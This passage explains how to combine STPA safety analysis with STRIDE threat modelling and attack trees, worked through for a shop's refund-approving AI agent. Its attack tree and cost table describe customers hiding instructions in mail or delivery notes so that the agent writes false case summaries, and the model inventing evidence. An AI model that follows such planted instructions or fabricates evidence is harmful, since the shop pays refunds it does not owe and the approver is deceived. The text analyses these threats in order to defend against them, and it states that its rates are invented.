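*Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) builds an attack-defence tree in three layers. The top layer contains only the attacker's goals. The middle layer covers how the attacker could interfere with each element of the control loop: the controller, actuator, controlled process and sensor. The bottom layer contains the weaknesses in actual components that would make this interference possible.

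The example is a German steel mill that attackers damaged in 2014. The attacker aims to kill people or cause great physical damage. In the middle layer, the attacker could falsify the furnace's temperature reading, increase the hot air or prevent cooling. To falsify the reading, the attacker moves from the mill's general network to its production network, then uses malware on the control system. Because every branch has to pass through the control loop, an analyst is less likely to stop at "the attacker gets into the network" without asking what happens to the furnace.

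Altawairqi and Maarek also attach a profile of the attacker's skill, motivation and means, so that the analyst can concentrate on attacks that person could carry out. The tree for a self-taught beginner would keep different branches from the tree for an expert who writes new tools. They describe the work as unfinished and don't count how many branches a profile removes. They warn that a profile should not stop the team from considering other attackers.

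### Which analysis should come first

After their second study of the Revolt boat, Torkildson and colleagues recommended going over a data-flow diagram twice. The analyst does this once before searching for unsafe control actions, so that the analysis includes links that no command uses, and again afterwards to look for causes of the unsafe control actions.

The main reason to start from losses instead is that a team cannot tell from a list of threats what matters. Liew and colleagues give the example of security staff who block access to data that the operations staff need to run the system. A team that had first agreed on what the system must do would be more likely to notice this problem. Starting from threats may also leave a team little time to work on the system structure, which Young and Leveson put first.

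These positions are closer than they seem. Torkildson and colleagues had already listed the boat's losses, including loss of information, and drawn its control structure before their first data-flow pass. Losses are also cheap to declare, at 7 of the 105 hours that STPA with STPA-Sec took on Revolt. A sensible order for the refund agent would be:

1. Declare the losses and hazards.
2. Draw the control structure and the data-flow diagram from the same description, and compare them for missing parts.
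3. Apply STRIDE to the stores and to any flow that carries neither a command nor feedback.
4. Find the unsafe control actions.
5. For the worst ones, use STRIDE and a catalogue to find out how an attacker could cause them.
6. Build an attack tree where the team has to choose between defences.

Nobody has tested this order against another with separate teams. Its advantage is that the third step protects the log even if the team runs out of time before the fifth.

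For the fifth step, the team needs a way to decide which components to analyse first. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) links security weaknesses to the safety of the whole system. As Liew and colleagues describe the method, the analyst maps each constraint to the components where someone could violate it, then starts the detailed security analysis with the components that have many or critical constraints. In the shop, the agent would come first because it can contribute to all three losses. The method covers integrity and availability but not confidentiality, so it could rank the order database too low.

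Analysts should also use later findings to revise earlier work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using threat scenarios to set the scope of an STPA analysis, then updating the threat models with the consequences of its loss scenarios. Results from testing a model can also inform the analyst's description of each controller's process model. If the shop's tests show that one hidden instruction in five misleads the agent, the approver should know this before trusting the agent's summaries.

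### Handing over the approver's mistake

The hand-over begins with the STPA-Sec scenario in which the approver relies on a false case summary and approves a refund the shop does not owe. The remaining task is to find out how the summary could be false.

A security analyst can now limit the search to the agent and three flows: the customer's mail, the order record and the summary. With STRIDE's tampering prompts, the analyst finds that someone could edit the order record or change the summary on its way to the approver. With the ATLAS entry on prompt injection, the analyst finds that someone could put instructions to the agent in the mail or in an order's delivery note. Bandara and colleagues would put both injection threats in their extra category for attacks on AI agents, so an analyst who also uses that category would count the same two threats only once.

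The results form a tree:

- The shop pays a refund that it does not owe because of a false summary (AND)
  - The summary is false (OR)
    - A customer hides an instruction in the mail
    - A customer hides an instruction in a delivery note
    - An employee edits the order record
    - Someone alters the summary on its way to the approver
    - The model invents evidence without any attack
  - The approver passes the claim

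The last way the summary could be false is through an accident, which an ordinary attack tree would omit. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) describes trees that combine failures, attacks and defences. The shop needs one here because the same defence may work against both failures and attacks.

Suppose the shop wants to compare a filter on incoming mail with a screen that shows the approver the original mail and the order record. The filter stops half of the hidden instructions in mail. The approver passes eight in ten false summaries without the screen and three in ten with it, as in the earlier attack tree. The screen makes no difference when an employee has edited the order record, because the record then supports the false claim. The rates in the second column are invented. The analyst can add them up because each false summary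 has only one cause.

| Why the summary is false | False summaries per 1,000 claims | Wrong refunds with no defence | With the filter | With the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the mail | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Instruction in a delivery note | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Edited order record | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Summary altered on the way | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Evidence invented by the model | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
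| **Total** | **20** | **16.0** | **12.0** | **6.5** |

The screen does better because it works against four of the five causes. Even a perfect mail filter would leave 8.0 wrong refunds. But the result depends on the approver reading the screen. If the approver passed more than about 59% of the false claims that the originals expose, the filter would be the better purchase. The shop should test the approver with a trial version of the screen before it pays for either defence.

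If the analyst used an attacker profile limited to customers with no access to the shop's systems, the edited record and the altered summary would not appear in this table. That limit might be reasonable for choosing a mail filter, but it would hide the one cause that the screen can't help with.

The attack tree doesn't include a forgetful customer's second claim, because the summary of that claim is accurate. The analyst should keep it as a separate STPA-Sec scenario with its own remedy.

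### Signs of a poor combination

Duplicate entries are the easiest fault to spot. In Benninghoff's final table for the bank, 11 entries describe only seven different scenarios. An attacker who alters a deposit or payment command appears three times, under three unsafe control actions. This repetition helps while the analyst is searching for scenarios because it shows how much harm one attack could do. But a team that counted the entries would overestimate how many scenarios it had found, and might assign the same repair to three people. It is better to write the scenario once and list the unsafe control actions it can cause.

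Another sign is a scenario that doesn't explain how the attack would happen. In Kaneko and colleagues' table for the speed controller, the elevation-of-privilege cell contains advice on limiting connections and withstanding heavy traffic, which are defences against denial of service. It doesn't explain how someone would gain extra rights. A grid of threat types makes this mistake likely, because an analyst may feel obliged to fill every cell.

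Threats are harder to judge when they aren't tied to a loss. The 2026 framework *STRIDE-AI* goes from data flows to a STRIDE table, then to attack trees, and finally to remedies chosen by risk score. The team doesn't list losses in any of these four steps, so it could produce a detailed tree for an attack that the system's owners hardly care about. The framework recommends software for testing some threats, including a tool that tries known jailbreaks on a model. Such a test shows whether the jailbreaks work, but the team still has to determine what the owners would lose from a successful attack.

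An analyst may find a threat that leads to no listed loss without having made a mistake. Benninghoff skipped repudiation because it did not affect the bank's listed hazards. The shop might likewise skip the threat of an approver who agrees to a friend's false claim and later denies it, since the money has already gone. But if the shop could never prove who approved the payment, it might not recover the money or stop the next false payment. In that case the team should link the threat to the first loss on the list, or ask the owners whether to add another.
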